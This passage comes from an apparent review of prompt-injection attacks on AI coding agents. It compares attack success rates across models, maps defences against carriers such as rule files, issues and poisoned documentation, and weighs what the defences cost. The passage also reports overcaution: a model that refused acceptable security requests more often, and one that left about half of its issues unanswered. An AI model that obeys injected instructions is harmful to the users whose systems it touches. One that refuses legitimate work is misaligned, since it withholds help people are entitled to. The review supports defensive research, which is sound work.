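| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 3.61% | 0.42% | 84.94% | 17.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
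| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking off | 0.15% | 0.20% | 40.30% | 37.51% |

(Each figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Thinking is the reasoning a model generates before it answers.)

Opus 5 looked safer than both Fable models against the earlier attacker, but was the most vulnerable of all against the stronger one. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak. VentureBeat reported in February that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed without safeguards, but that result is now weak evidence of how the model would fare against a better attacker.

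The probes helped most models considerably but barely changed Sonnet 5's results against the stronger attacker. Even with probes, that attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Fable 5.1's results depend heavily on another model. When a separate safeguard classifies a request as risky for cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64 per cent of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack occurred when Opus 4.8 answered, and none occurred in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the safeguard may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left Fable 5.1 with easier requests.

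Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection if they keep trying. This objection is weaker for coding agents, because anyone can try out an attack privately on a commercial product, as Yang, Hou and colleagues did for *Trojan Horse*. The attacker still has to guess what the victim will ask for.

Another Gray Swan benchmark reuses attacks that people submitted to public competitions. The estimated attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 1.0 per cent over 15 attempts per scenario, and 0.3 per cent in the coding scenarios. OpenAI reports 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of nearly the same size. The two companies left different safeguards on, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

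The same model's result in coding was 0.3 or 56.87 per cent, depending on whether the attacker could adapt. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* puts Opus 5's rate on the competition attacks at 2.0 per cent when the model was released. The rate was 4.8 per cent after Gray Swan enlarged the set.

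OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23 per cent for the previous model to 99.79 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These tests also use GPT-Red, so they may overstate the model's resistance to unfamiliar attackers.

These figures are no longer the newest. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card for Fable 5.1's successor in November, and that card has its own section on prompt injection. The September tests also measure only whether a model follows an injected instruction, so a low rate isn't evidence that the model resists insecure examples or misleading names.

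### Defences by family

The next table combines these general defences with narrower ones tested on particular carriers. "Untested" means none of the coding studies discussed so far measured that combination separately. "Nothing to block" is an inference from how the defence works, and applies where the harm is insecure code.

| Defence | Metadata | Rule files and skills | Issues, pull requests, READMEs | Retrieved knowledge | Comments | Renamed code |
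|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to rank sources | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Marking text by origin | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Written warnings or security advice | Untested | Helped most models | Helped | Helped partly | Small effect | Little effect |
| Detectors on incoming material | Failed | Mixed | Unreliable | Missed about a quarter | Mixed | Helped partly |
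| Filtering by author | Untested | Stopped outsiders' attacks | Stopped outsiders' attacks | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Restricting tools | Untested | Helped partly | Helped partly | Nothing to block | Nothing to block | Nothing to block |
| Approval by a person or an automated check | Untested | Untested | Untested | Nothing to block | Nothing to block | Nothing to block |
| Separating plan from data, as in CaMeL | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
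| Scanning the generated code | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught most flaws | Caught all, but the test guaranteed it |

Of the 54 combinations, 31 are untested. Many of these involve the best-known general defences, because researchers have measured those defences mainly on office tasks. System cards include coding scenarios, but their results cover a whole model or product and don't separate the effect of one training method or one carrier.

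Several entries rest on a single study. The detector that failed on metadata was a perplexity filter, and another kind of detector might do better. The entry for security advice on retrieved knowledge refers to CodeGuarder. For comments, "mixed" covers both CodeSentinel's fairly good scores and a perplexity filter that blocked too many normal requests. Adversarial fine-tuning has no row because researchers tried it against renamed code only on small classifiers.

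The table also leaves out some narrower measures. Removing hidden text helps only when the payload is hidden, and signed tool definitions help only when someone impersonates a publisher or changes a tool after approval. Poisoned documentation is an exception to "nothing to block" because it makes the agent install a package, which a list of approved packages can prevent.

Judging by the table, a team that runs an agent on issues filed by strangers should start with author filters and restricted tools. Neither does much against insecure suggestions, so a team worried about those should focus on checking the code that goes into a knowledge base and the code the assistant writes.

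### What the defences cost

Some defences make an assistant refuse or spoil legitimate work. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model resisted injection better than its predecessor, but also refused acceptable security-related requests in Claude Code more often. The card doesn't show that one change caused the other. In Nakibly and Babo's replay of real attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 followed none of them but left about half of the issues unanswered.

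Cleaning the context can also reduce performance when there is no attack. When Cheng and colleagues ran CodeSentinel on harmless samples, the share of correct solutions on MBPP, a standard set of programming tasks, fell by about 6 percentage points. Exact matches on RepoBench, a test of completion across a repository, fell by almost 33 points. They attribute the RepoBench drop to changed wording, and a measure of overall similarity stayed at 94 per cent.

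Safeguards can also interfere with one another. To prevent misuse, a cybersecurity classifier sends Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. In the coding tests, it sent most requests there, even though attackers could manipulate Opus 4.8. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

Restrictions break workflows when they block something the task needs. An agent without network access can't download a missing package, and a reviewer that ignores outsiders can't review their contributions. An agent that only labels issues can do without the network and the terminal, but one that sets up new projects needs both. In Isbarov and colleagues' live workflows, the four strongest measures together stopped every attack, but only three of five ordinary reviews still worked.

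Approval prompts rely on the user's attention. Anthropic's testers rejected only about one in seven dangerous commands, and fewer as a session went on. One alternative is to ask only before consequential actions. OpenAI gives its models a written policy to do this, and tested it on workplace software tasks where mistakes such as unauthorised purchases were easy to make. The policy lowered the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so the results don't show how well the policy would work against an injection. The policy also works only if the model follows it, so it can't replace a limit that the harness enforces.

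Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of prompts by combining the injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both. If the probes miss a share *a* of attacks and the classifier misses a share *b*, both miss

*a* × *b*

of them, provided the two fail independently. With invented misses of 10 per cent each, only 1 per cent would get through. But a payload that makes a harmful step look like routine setup might pass both, and the combined rate would then be higher. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in auto mode across 110 scenarios. The card gives no such figure for coding.

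### Better models or firmer limits?

Some developers expect better models to solve most of the problem. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wrote in July that "Opus 5 is very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder described the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, after attacks on its browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios. OpenAI's results also show improvement, with attacks that succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeding 0.21 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Training also avoids most of the inconvenience of restricting what a model can do, because a model that can tell a malicious request from a legitimate one can keep its tools.

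Maloyan and Namiot argue instead that defending against prompt injection requires changes to the architecture, and that filters added afterwards won't be enough. The blogger cozypet makes a related point about Claude Opus 4.8, which resisted injection less well than Opus 4.7 when Anthropic tested the models without safeguards. On this view, the harness protected users of the newer model, and an upgrade doesn't necessarily make an agent safer.

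The September coding tests support using firm limits where the danger is an unauthorised action. About five weeks after Cherny's comment, Anthropic published results in which the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, even with probes. That attacker had unusual advantages, and newer models may do better. But even if attacks rarely succeed, an attacker who can try many times or reach many users may need only one success. A properly enforced limit on what the agent can access holds however many times the attacker tries.

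Limits on actions do much less to prevent insecure code, because the assistant can write it with its normal permissions. Resisting injected instructions is not enough either, because the model also has to write a safe query when the surrounding names, comments and examples all point to an unsafe one. Developers could train models to do this directly, which would also help on projects where the existing code is bad but nobody planted anything.
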